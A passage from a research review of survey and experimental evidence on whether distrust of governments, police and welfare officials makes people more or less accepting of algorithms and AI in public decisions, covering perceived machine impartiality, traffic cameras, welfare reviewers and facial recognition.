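A British experiment suggests that people's reactions to AI in government depend largely on how it is described. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had respondents read about either humans or AI handling tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency increased trust in government but left people feeling they had less control. Other descriptions mentioned that AI's decisions are hard to assess, that the government may be unable to stop using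 it, or that citizens may have no way to challenge it. These sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control.

People who distrust the government may think of these drawbacks unprompted, which could be one way their distrust extends to its algorithms. The result also makes correlations harder to interpret. If people who trust their government are keener on its algorithms, this could be because the algorithms work well and have increased trust in the government.

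### Comparing countries

In IE University's 2021 survey, support for giving some parliamentary seats to an AI was highest in China, where people usually report high trust in their government. Most Americans were opposed, despite their low trust in theirs. If distrust of government made people want machines, we might expect the opposite. This evidence is weak, though, because Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticise their government. China's parliament also has little independent power, so giving some of its seats to an AI would change less than it would in Europe.

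Global Dialogues surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is too few to settle the question. A much larger survey in 2020 covered 142 countries and, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI decision-making. But those regions differ in many ways besides trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a pattern that resembles substitution, but the alternative to government was technology companies, not machines. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about how to regulate AI. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government regulation to self-regulation by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people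 look for alternatives to the state where it is less equipped to govern complex technologies.

Within countries, however, trust in government did not predict whether someone wanted AI regulated at all. This may be because someone who expects the government to misuse AI has a reason to want strict rules, but also a reason to doubt that the government would apply them to itself.

Even a clear difference between countries would not establish much about individuals. People in low-trust countries could be more enthusiastic about AI because their economies are growing quickly or their populations are young. The most enthusiastic people in those countries could also be the ones who trust the government most.

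### Wealth, experience and news coverage

Better-off people may be more likely both to trust institutions and to like AI. Trust in institutions would then seem to carry over to AI even if neither attitude affected the other. In the survey of 142 countries, 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely to decide how an organisation uses AI and less likely to be subject to its decisions.

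Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 Hungarians about decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and investment, and randomly varied whether a human or an automated system was involved. People trusted the human-supported decisions more except in investment, but the difference was smaller among those who understood AI well or worried little about privacy. Knowledge and privacy concerns were not randomly assigned, so they may not explain the smaller difference. People who worry little about privacy may be those who trust institutions with their data.

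Knowledge of statistics seems to have a different effect from knowledge of AI. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a study of 1,921 people from 20 countries, reports that people with more statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. Researchers who don't account for such differences could find a misleading positive or negative link between trust in government and acceptance of AI.

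News about a failure can also damage trust in both a government and its algorithms. In early 2021, Bavaria used an algorithm to assign vaccination appointments by age, with older people first. It gave younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, a random age between 80 and 100, so almost all of them ranked ahead of people who really were 80. Few 80-year-olds got an appointment, and staff had to contact the rest by hand. A Bavarian who read about this could reasonably have lost faith in both the algorithm and the health authorities. A survey would then find that people who distrusted the authorities also tended to distrust their algorithm, although the algorithm's failure had caused both kinds of distrust.

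### Political ideology

Ideology affects both attitudes to AI and trust in whoever is in power. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 people how comfortable they were relying on AI. People who were one standard deviation more socially conservative were, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI for medical diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. Conservatives saw these uses as riskier, which accounted for most of the difference in comfort. The effects are modest, and political views were not randomly assigned.

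They may also be out of date. According to *Support for AI Development*, Republican support for developing AI seems to have overtaken Democratic support in December 2024. Trust in the government changed sides at about the same time. AP-NORC (2026), an American polling centre, asked people whether they trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount:

| Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
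| Republicans | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |

In 2024, people who trusted the government could have been keener on AI because more of them were Democrats, and in 2026 because more of them were Republicans. In either year, a survey would seem to show trust in government carrying over to AI. A study would have to account for party to find out whether distrust itself made any difference.

The reversal is also some evidence against substitution. If distrust of government made people favor machines, Democrats should have become more supportive of AI relative to Republicans as they lost trust in the government. Instead, Republicans became relatively more supportive. However, supporting AI development is different from wanting AI to make government decisions, and Republicans may have been following the new administration's enthusiasm for the technology.

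## Do people who expect discrimination believe that machines are fairer?

Many people who expect discrimination believe that machines are fairer, and they become more favorable to machines when they expect a human to be biased against them. But most of them often still choose the human, because people want more from a decision maker than impartiality. Their belief that machines are fairer can weaken when they learn how a machine came to discriminate.

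### Why a machine might seem impartial

Suppose a 62-year-old applies for a business loan and suspects that the bank's loan officer looks down on older borrowers. A computer program has no feelings about older people, so the applicant infers that it will base its decision only on income and credit history. The applicant therefore expects better odds from the program than from the officer, and chooses it. The same reasoning could lead a woman to choose an algorithm over a recruiter, or a Black patient to want an algorithm to allocate ventilators in a pandemic.

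This reasoning can fail in several ways. A program that learned from the officer's past decisions could give older borrowers lower scores even though it has no feelings about them. An applicant can believe that the program is impartial and still choose the officer, perhaps hoping to persuade the officer. And someone who expects fair treatment from the officer gains little from an impartial program.

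In the toy model, a person who reasons this way has a low *c*, because the contempt they expect from the officer does not lower their opinion of the program. Learning that the program was trained on the officer's decisions should raise *c*.

In seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022, *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*) found that people tended to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans, because they thought algorithms were more accurate and less emotional. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination.

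People may expect an algorithm to be fair because they think it is accurate or because they think it has no emotions. Seeing it make mistakes gives them reason to doubt its accuracy, but not to think it has emotions, so they could lose confidence in its judgments and still believe it bears no ill will.

### From believing to choosing

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager would decide whether to hire them and one where an AI program would. They rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 to +10, with positive numbers favouring the AI. The average rating was 4.2, yet 76.7% chose the HR manager.

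Participants also thought that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account. So at least some people prefer humans because they expect to benefit from human partiality. Of those who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased.

Nothing in that scenario suggested that the manager was prejudiced. In their next experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 other people that the human decision maker preferred applicants with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, gender or age. Participants made four choices, about hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan.

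| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Probably in their favour | 37% |
| Could go either way | 63% |
| Probably against them | 81% |

Most participants who didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them chose the AI, even though they had as much reason to hope for favouritism as to fear prejudice. They may have objected to bias on principle or disliked the risk.

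The descriptions in this experiment favored the AI. In the admissions scenario, for example, participants read that the program picked the best students and showed no preference for any demographic group. Real applicants rarely get such a guarantee, and those who distrust a university may not believe one. The result therefore shows that people prefer an impartial machine to a prejudiced human. It would be more surprising if they had assumed the machine was impartial without being told.

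In a third experiment, Claudy and colleagues dropped the guarantee. They asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager applying for a job at a department store. Half read that people in their industry respected them highly, and the other half read that people in their industry looked down on them. An AI interviewer was the choice of 19.3% of the first group and 41.4% of the second, so most people who expected contempt still chose a human. Claudy and colleagues write that the preference for humans reverses when people have potential human bias in mind, but this happened only in their second experiment, not in their third.

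It is also unclear how much of the 22-point difference comes from expecting bias. Participants whom the industry looked down on also felt less qualified than the other candidates. Some may have chosen the AI because they dreaded having to impress a person, rather than because they wanted an impartial judge.

### A test with real money

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that fear of bias draws people to machines. The experiment's 212 participants, nearly all students, came from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool. Their choices affected how much money they took home, unlike those of Claudy and colleagues' participants.

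Participants first earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving an intelligence-test puzzle. Chugunova and Luhan then paired them up and let each choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. The human decision maker was another volunteer, who received a flat fee and had nothing to gain from favouring anyone.

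Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people in the UK and Germany what a fair split would be, and the algorithm imitated their answers. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other had earned none, about 76% of these people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm had about a 76% chance of doing the same. Participants knew that it drew on a survey of several hundred people, but not exactly how it worked.

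Chugunova and Luhan made bias possible by asking everyone which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier research had found that sharing even a trivial taste like this can lead people to favour their own group. Some participants learned which painting their partner and the human decision maker had chosen, and knew that the decision maker had the same information. The rest heard no more about the paintings.

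| Scope for bias by the human | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None, because nobody learned the others' paintings | 63.3% |
| None, because both partners chose the same painting | 63.5% |
| Human might favour the participant | 63.4% |
| Human might favour the partner | 64.6% |

Participants liked the algorithm, and the threat of bias made no detectable difference to how much they liked it. They had noticed the threat, since those who learned about the paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower for fairness and satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

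The experiment shows that most people in such a group can prefer an algorithm without any reason to fear discrimination. It is also evidence against the idea that any hint of favouritism makes people choose a machine. But it is weak evidence about people with a history of unfair treatment, because sharing a taste in paintings with a stranger is very different from sharing a race with the people a police force keeps stopping. The human decision makers in the experiment also did not detectably favour their own group, and participants may have guessed that they wouldn't.

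The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation from Chugunova and Luhan's regression, the threat of an unfavourable bias could have raised support for the algorithm by as much as 13 percentage points. An effect of that size would still matter, though it is smaller than the 22-point difference in Claudy and colleagues' retail experiment.

Most participants chose the algorithm, perhaps also because they wanted impartiality in general. They could have been thinking from the start of human biases that have nothing to do with paintings. Those who thought it was easy for humans to make unbiased decisions were somewhat more likely to choose the human, though the evidence for this link is weak. Participants may also have trusted the opinions of several hundred people over the opinion of one. If they had been worried about getting an eccentric decision maker, cautious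 participants should have been especially likely to choose the algorithm, but attitudes to risk did not predict the choice.

Participants then rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction, even after Chugunova and Luhan accounted for how many tokens each person gained or lost. The algorithm scored lower partly because it decided separately about each type of token, which left 13% of its decisions following no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

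The quarter-point gap remained after Chugunova and Luhan accounted for these inconsistencies. Participants also did not rate a decision more highly when it came from the type of decision maker they had chosen. Someone who chooses a machine in advance may therefore be no more willing to accept its decisions, which matters for perceived legitimacy.

### Do the groups most exposed to discrimination believe it?

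Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally, and that members of stigmatised groups share this belief. American surveys suggest that these groups hold it less widely. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 adults, in which 45% of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. For criminal justice algorithms, the figures were 61% and 49%.

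Those questions were only about algorithms, and Black Americans may think even less of bankers and judges. Pew came closer to a comparison in a later survey, when it asked people who see racial bias in hiring as an issue whether AI could improve matters. According to the news outlet Capital B, 47% of Black respondents thought so, compared with 54% of white and Hispanic respondents and 64% of Asian Americans. Black respondents were also the most likely to say that AI would make the problem worse (20%, compared with 13% of all adults).

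Black Americans were the least hopeful group, though they should have been the most hopeful if experience of discrimination simply made machines look fairer. Even so, more Black respondents seem to have expected an improvement from AI than expected harm. Substitution and carry-over could both be contributing to these results.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, examined what kind of machine people would consider fair. They recruited 1,193 Americans, who read about an algorithm that helped companies decide whom to interview or helped courts decide whom to release on bail. All of them learned that it had trained on past human decisions. What they learned next varied at random:

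- the algorithm treated people equally, whatever their demographic group (fair);
- it gave priority to groups that had historically suffered discrimination (affirmative);
- it gave priority to groups that had historically enjoyed favour (discriminatory);
- nothing further (control).

Participants of every political leaning, race and gender rated the fair algorithm well and the discriminatory one badly. They also rated the fair algorithm as fairer than the control algorithm, so they had not assumed that the control treated people equally. White and non-white participants did not detectably differ in their views of the control, so there is no sign that non-white participants trusted machines more by default.

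Participants disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In the hiring experiment, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did. In the bail experiment, non-white participants thought it was about as good as the fair algorithm, while white participants thought it was about as bad as the discriminatory one. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different views of who has suffered discrimination. Reading two paragraphs about historical injustice did not change participants' ratings.

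The study did not include human decision makers, and its non-white group combined people with very different experiences. Still, it suggests a limit to the appeal of a machine that ignores group membership. Some people who have faced discrimination may think a machine that corrects for past injustice is just as fair, and promising such corrections would alienate others.

### What happens when the machine turns out to be biased?

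In the last part of their research, Jago and Laurin told people how algorithms train on human judgments and decisions, and examined how far this changed the preference for algorithms among those who anticipated discrimination. Someone who chose an algorithm to avoid biased recruiters has less reason to want one trained on their decisions, though they might hope that the prejudices of many recruiters would partly cancel out. Jago and Laurin concluded from all seven studies that algorithms appear less discriminatory than humans, and that this makes people more comfortable with them, perhaps mistakenly.

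Sarial-Abi and Giannetti tested whether the cause of a machine's bias matters to the people it harms. They told 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes when letting new doctors into its buildings. Participants read that the system had either disadvantaged or favoured Black doctors, and some were also told that unrepresentative training data was the cause. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to recommend the hospitals.

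| Effect of the mistake | Cause was unrepresentative data | Cause was not unrepresentative data |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged Black doctors | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| Favoured Black doctors | 3.93 | 3.76 |

When unrepresentative data was given as the cause, participants were clearly less willing to recommend hospitals whose system had disadvantaged Black doctors. Without that explanation, their willingness did not differ significantly by whether the system had harmed or helped Black doctors.

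Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people react this way because they resent an algorithm that seems to sort people into social categories as a prejudiced human would. They report a similar reaction when an algorithm used a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, but not when it relied on factual differences between groups, such as women taking more leave on average to care for relatives. In another of their experiments, 191 women read about a recruitment algorithm that was biased either against or in favour of female candidates. The women rated the company about one point lower on a seven-point scale when the bias was against women. In a statistical analysis, their sense that the algorithm relied on stereotypes accounted for only about a fifth of that difference.

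A simpler reading of the hospital result is that participants blamed the system's makers, who have motives even if the machine has none. Unrepresentative data suggests that the makers failed to check whether the system worked on Black faces, and participants could have blamed them for not caring, which would be carry-over. The experiments can't settle this, since participants rated the organisations and never compared an algorithm with a human.

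How people react to a biased machine can also depend on whom the bias harms. In Oh's experiment with 604 people, participants of colour considered an algorithm less fair and trusted it less when it discriminated against them personally. White participants did not show this pattern.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) directly compared algorithms with humans in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Some participants believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others believed they came from a statistical model. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

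Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all for people who were predicted not to repay but did. These four people were two women and two men in one version and four women in the other.

The predictions were identical, but participants who saw the model's name on them rated them 0.33 standard deviations less fair by the end. They were also 0.53 standard deviations less keen for their own bank to use the model than to employ the analyst. The gap appeared only after the first mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants similarly turned against a model after seeing it make a mistake.

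When the first mistake was part of a pattern against women, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 standard deviations further than the analyst's. When the mistakes affected both sexes, the gap was not statistically significant. But only about 45 people saw each version, and the gaps after an unbiased mistake were in the same direction, so the evidence that bias in particular makes people judge a model more harshly than an analyst is suggestive at best.

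The written comments are consistent with this. Two participants who had watched the analyst reject only creditworthy women still called the analyst fair, while someone who had seen the model do the same called it "pretty sexist". Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect humans to make biased mistakes. On this view, a biased machine disappoints people more than a biased person does because they expected the machine to be impartial.

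But Mok and colleagues' participants had not rated the model fairer than the analyst before the first mistake, so it isn't clear that they expected more of it. Claudy and colleagues' participants did think AI was more impartial from the outset. This may be because they were asked to compare AI with humans directly, whereas each of Mok and colleagues' participants saw only the analyst or only the model. People may think of impartiality as an advantage of machines mainly when they are prompted to compare.

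### Accepting a machine that is not impartial

Someone can want a machine without believing it is impartial, if it would still leave them better off. Suppose courts jail 300 of every 1,000 Black defendants before trial and 200 of every 1,000 white defendants, and a new algorithm would cut these numbers to 200 and 100. A third fewer Black defendants would go to jail, but they would be twice as likely as white defendants to be jailed, up from 1.5 times. A person who cares most about how many Black people are in jail would welcome the algorithm, though someone more concerned with equality between groups might reject it.

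*Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation* reports two conjoint experiments with 973 Black Americans, one on pretrial detention and the other on traffic-camera tickets. Both randomly varied how unequal the outcomes would be between groups and the overall effect on harmful outcomes. Respondents were willing to tolerate some disparity in exchange for certain net improvements for their community.

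This is consistent with Bansak and Paulson's finding that Americans in general gave less weight to closing a racial gap than to reducing errors. The result is more telling among Black respondents, because the disparity would harm them. People can therefore still favor a machine after seeing evidence that it is biased, as long as they believe that the current system treats them worse.

People who distrust the institution will find it hard to believe in the benefits. Conjoint profiles present a system's effects as facts, but a city that wants to install cameras can only predict them. A resident who thinks the city has misled people before may be sure the disparity will occur but suspect that the city is promising the improvement just to win support.

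### Less outrage is not more trust

People may be calmer about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, which could look like a sign that they trust algorithms more. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants included American online workers, a broad British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. The researchers based their scenario on an Amazon algorithm for screening job applicants, which marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. Some participants read that an algorithm had rated women unfairly, and others that an HR specialist had.

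Participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they were less likely to think that prejudice had motivated it. The same belief makes machines seem impartial, but here people apply it after the harm is done. It leads them to think that the machine acted without malice, but not necessarily to expect it to do better next time, so they may still refuse to use it until someone has fixed it.

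People can feel little outrage at a machine and still distrust it, because outrage is about blame for what has happened and trust is about what will happen. Mok and colleagues' participants judged a model's mistakes less fair than an analyst's identical ones, and they could have done so without feeling angry at the model. A survey that found little anger about a biased welfare algorithm would therefore not show that claimants wanted to keep it.

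The finding about outrage is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results are unlikely to come from a disagreement between rival research groups. People's views of what motivates a machine's decisions may depend on the details of the scenario.

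If people blame algorithms less, the institutions that use them may benefit. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. But companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their staff, reduced inequality between men and women. According to Bonezzi and Ostinelli, the belief that algorithms treat everyone equally makes people more ready to accept stereotypes and less willing to act against outcomes that may be discriminatory. People who believe a decision maker is impartial may conclude that the applicants were weak when it rejects most of those from one group.

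Someone who picks a machine to escape a prejudiced official therefore takes on a different risk. The machine may be less likely to discriminate, but if it does, other people may be slower to believe that anything is wrong.

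## Does distrust of police and welfare officials make automation more attractive?

Black Americans are more likely to choose a red-light camera over police officers when the officers are white, and distrust of the police is the most likely reason. In decisions about welfare applications, distrust seems to weaken people's preference for a human official without making them prefer AI. People who distrust the police are less likely to support police use of machines to help find people.

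### Officials who share one's background

The main experiments are based on representative bureaucracy, the theory that people view government more favourably when its officials share their background. Gaozhao and Wright distinguish three forms of representation. In passive representation, an agency's staff resemble the population they serve, so a city that is 40% Black has a police force that is about 40% Black. In active representation, officials use their discretion to benefit people from their own group. In symbolic representation, people think better of an agency when they see someone like themselves working there, even if officials act no differently.

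The symbolic effect can be strong. Gaozhao and Wright cite research in which Black citizens rated a police department more highly when it had more Black officers, even if it performed worse and faced more complaints of misconduct. White citizens' views of police fairness did not depend on the officers' race in the same way, perhaps because they have less reason to worry about how officers will treat them. *Does Black and Blue Matter?* (Alston and Owens, 2023) cites a Gallup poll in which 56% of white Americans and 18% of Black Americans felt very confident that their local police would treat them with respect and courtesy.

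A machine has no race, so it does not represent any racial group. Black citizens therefore lose some representation when a machine replaces a Black official, but not when it replaces a white one. If the theory is right, they should be more open to a machine when the alternative is a white official. In that case, mistrust of white officials would make them more willing to accept a machine as a substitute.

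### The camera or the officer

Miller and Keiser tested this prediction in December 2019 with their story about the dangerous junction. They recruited 116 Black and 278 white Americans through Mechanical Turk. According to Université Laval, 59% of Black respondents preferred the camera when the photograph showed white officers, compared with 43% when it showed Black officers. Among white respondents, the difference was not significant.

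Université Laval also reports that 69% and 45% of Black respondents rated the camera favourably "quant à l'équité et leur préférence personnelle" (on fairness and personal preference). These can't be the shares who rated the camera higher on both, because at most 59% could have done so after seeing white officers. They most likely refer to fairness alone, which Miller and Keiser also measured. If so, some Black respondents thought the camera was fairer than white officers but didn't prefer it.

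The evidence is weaker for preference than for the other measure. If about half of the 116 Black respondents saw each photograph, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to 34 percentage points for the 16-point difference in preference, and 7 to 41 points for the 24-point difference on the other measure (69% versus 45%). The photograph probably had an effect, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large.

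It is also unclear which photograph changed Black respondents' answers. *Humans or Machines* planned a control group that would see no photograph, but the published experiment had only the two versions. White officers may have pushed Black respondents towards the camera, or Black officers may have drawn them away from it. If Black officers drew them away, the 59% could be close to the figure for Black respondents asked about any police force, since many people probably picture white officers by default.

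### What a camera spares the driver

Respondents also ranked the factors behind their fairness ratings. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of a search among their top two, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. These percentages represent only about 21 and 9 people, but the difference suggests that some respondents wanted to avoid the encounter as well as a biased decision.

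In *Police Reform*, a later article about the experiment, Keiser and Miller also emphasise the encounter between drivers and police. They note that traffic stops can turn violent, and that police stop Black drivers more often and search them on weaker evidence. A red-light camera can impose a fine without a stop that might lead to a search or violence.

Alston and Owens provide some evidence that this matters to people even when they have money at stake. They asked Black and white subjects to imagine driving through a real but unnamed American city with a speed limit of 45 mph. Subjects earned more for driving faster, but risked a fixed fine. Their chance of getting a ticket depended on their speed, their own characteristics and the city's real ticketing records. In slightly simplified notation, the value of choosing a speed *s* is:

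value of speed *s* = *p*(*s*) × value of being stopped + (1 − *p*(*s*)) × reward for speed *s*

Here *p*(*s*) is the driver's own estimate of the chance of a ticket. Black subjects gave higher estimates than white subjects at all but the fastest speeds. They also drove more slowly, at about 46 mph compared with 49. But expected fines could not explain the difference in speed, even after Alston and Owens accounted for subjects' willingness to take risks. One explanation is that Black subjects expected a stop to harm them in ways beyond the fine, such as through fear or humiliation.

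That extra cost is what remains after the model accounts for money and risk, so it could include other factors missing from the model. If the interpretation is right, though, a camera should appeal to Black drivers even when it issues as many tickets as an officer would.

The same experiment gives less support to the idea that representation changes behaviour. Black subjects chose about the same speed whether or not most of the officers were white, and neither group consistently expected more tickets from one kind of force than the other. Yet Black subjects were willing to pay 167% more than white subjects to learn the force's racial make-up, and 12% of them said they had considered officers' race when choosing a speed, twice the share among white subjects. In a follow-up survey, Black respondents expected Black officers to treat Black drivers better than white officers would.

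People can therefore care who might stop them without changing how they drive. Similarly, someone who says in a survey that they prefer a camera might not go to a council meeting to argue for one.

Cameras also become more popular when people hear about these advantages. Rutgers reports that 71% of participants who read the racial justice message supported cameras, compared with 57% of those who read only how the cameras would work. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition* reports that the message did not provoke a backlash, although it had no effect on some groups. The message mentioned both reducing bias and limiting contact with the police, so the experiment can't show which of them people valued.

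### Are the cameras impartial?

In practice, traffic cameras appear to be closer to neutral than police officers are. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, found that camera tickets matched the racial mix of drivers on each road better than police stops did. The researchers used phone location data to estimate who was driving on particular roads in Chicago (UIC Today, *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*). They had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhood where each ticket was sent, so the comparison is approximate. The cameras still ticketed Black drivers slightly more often than their share of the traffic would predict.

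By contrast, ProPublica reports that Chicago's cameras ticket Black and Latino drivers the most. Both findings can be true, because Black drivers will get more tickets if the city puts more cameras on the roads they use. ProPublica also cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which cameras in Black neighbourhoods issued a disproportionate share of the tickets in Washington, D.C.

Residents have reason to prefer a traffic camera to a police officer at the same junction, but if they look at a map of the whole city, they may see the same unequal enforcement as before, now carried out more cheaply.

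### Welfare officials

In October 2020, Gaozhao, Wright and Mylah Gainey tested a similar prediction about welfare in a conjoint experiment. The reviewers in the experiment checked whether applicants were eligible and had completed their forms. The researchers expected Black respondents and women to prefer an algorithm to an official who did not share their race or sex.

Black respondents preferred officials to algorithms overall. They were 16.6 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer if it was a government agent rather than an algorithm, compared with 11.6 points for white respondents. Black respondents were also over 10 points more likely to choose a Black official than another official, while white respondents showed no such preference for their own race.

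Women preferred female officials to male ones by 7.6 points. But the official's sex made no clear difference to their choice between an official and an algorithm.

The results for Black respondents partly resemble those of the camera experiment. In both experiments, the human lost some or all of their advantage over the machine when they did not share the respondent's race. In the camera experiment, this led a majority to prefer the machine, while in the welfare experiment it left Black respondents with no clear preference between the algorithm and the official. In terms of the toy model, *c* could be below 1 in both cases, with welfare officials having a larger initial advantage.

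This reading depends on very little data. Respondents saw 5,820 reviewer profiles, and the analysis of officials alone used 5,023, which leaves 797 algorithms. So at most 797 of the 2,910 pairs offered a choice between a human and an algorithm. Black respondents, a minority of the sample, made only some of those choices, which the researchers then divided by the official's race. The study could easily have missed a moderate preference either way.

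### Why might the results differ?

Both studies used Mechanical Turk, so the source of the respondents is unlikely to explain the difference. Timing is unlikely to explain it either. The welfare experiment took place a few months after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, when Black Americans probably distrusted officials more than they had in December 2019, and that should have made the algorithm more attractive.

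The danger of the encounter may be a better explanation. A driver may fear for their life during a police stop, and a machine could spare them that encounter. A machine that checks forms lacks this advantage, since an applicant may never meet the person who reviews theirs. Gaozhao and Wright deliberately chose a low-stakes task in which race would matter less.

People may also want welfare officials to use discretion, but not police officers. Suppose a welfare applicant can't provide a payslip because their employer has gone out of business. A sympathetic official might accept a bank statement, while the applicant may not know what an algorithm would do. A police officer at a junction could also be lenient, but a Black driver who expects bias has less reason to count on it. This explanation would fit respondents' view that officials are better than algorithms at applying equity.

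The machines are quite different too. A red-light camera applies one rule that everyone knows, and a driver who stops at red lights has little to fear from it. An algorithm that assesses welfare applications may weigh many factors that the applicant can't see. Someone could distrust officials and still think an opaque algorithm is worse.

Finally, the camera experiment drew more attention to race by using photographs, while the welfare experiment gave an official's race as one line in a profile. No experiment has yet varied the danger, the discretion and the type of machine separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. But the danger of a stop seems the most important, given what respondents said about searches.

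### When the police run the machine

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested how much it matters who uses the machine in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed 4,198 Americans about an AI tool that either the local sheriff or the FBI was considering. Some respondents were told the tool would predict where crime was likely so that the agency could send officers there. Others were told it would review the agency's own cases for signs of misconduct. Every description mentioned concerns about errors and privacy.

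On a five-point scale, respondents trusted the sheriff 0.27 points more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool (0.14 points) and to share personal data with it (0.12 points). Since the agency was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that people's attitudes to an institution affect their attitudes to its machines.

It is less clear how much trust in an agency carries over to its use of AI. The trust question was about the agency, so some of the 0.27-point difference may have nothing to do with AI. When Schiff and colleagues asked whether respondents supported the plan, the sheriff's advantage was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the midpoint.

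The preference for the sheriff also depended on politics. Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of AI about 0.6 points more than the FBI's, while strong Democrats trusted it slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so Republicans may have preferred the sheriff more because of party than because the office is local.

Some respondents read that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully, but this made no detectable difference to their support or trust. Whether distrust of an institution carries over to its tools may therefore depend more on whose interests people think it serves than on how well it does its job. However, the warning was mild, because the agency also said it hoped to have the expertise in future.

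### Predicting crime or catching bad officers

People who distrust the police might welcome AI that looks for police misconduct and oppose AI that sends officers into their neighbourhood. Schiff and colleagues' survey found almost identical overall support for the two uses, but Republicans favoured predictive policing relative to misconduct detection, and Democrats leaned the other way.

Black respondents supported predictive policing less, relative to misconduct detection, than other respondents did (*p* = 0.049), but they did not differ significantly on trust, taxes or sharing data. With four outcomes, one result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence. Black respondents may also doubt that a police force will act on what the misconduct tool finds, which would make a tool meant to protect them less appealing.

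Democrats' answers are harder to explain by carry-over. They rated the police about 16 points lower than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, yet strong Democrats supported both uses of AI more than strong Republicans did. Average support for predictive policing was 2.99 among strong Democrats and 2.70 among strong Republicans. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may simply have liked AI more, or that they may have preferred the risk of algorithmic bias to human bias in policing, which would be substitution.

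More recent evidence shows the opposite pattern. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, reports that in a survey of 952 people about thirteen police uses of AI, conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen. The two surveys' different samples and measures of politics could explain the reversal, but so could Republicans' growing support for AI. If Democrats in 2021 had wanted AI mainly because they distrusted officers, their support should have lasted longer.

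In the same survey, members of racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of predictive policing and facial recognition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for politics and other characteristics. Race may still matter, because experience of the police can shape people's politics, so controlling for politics may remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

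### Facial recognition

The clearest evidence linking distrust of the police to opposition to the technology they use comes from research on facial recognition. In January 2025, the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). It found that 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it, but support varied greatly with trust in the police.

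| Trust in the police | Support police facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

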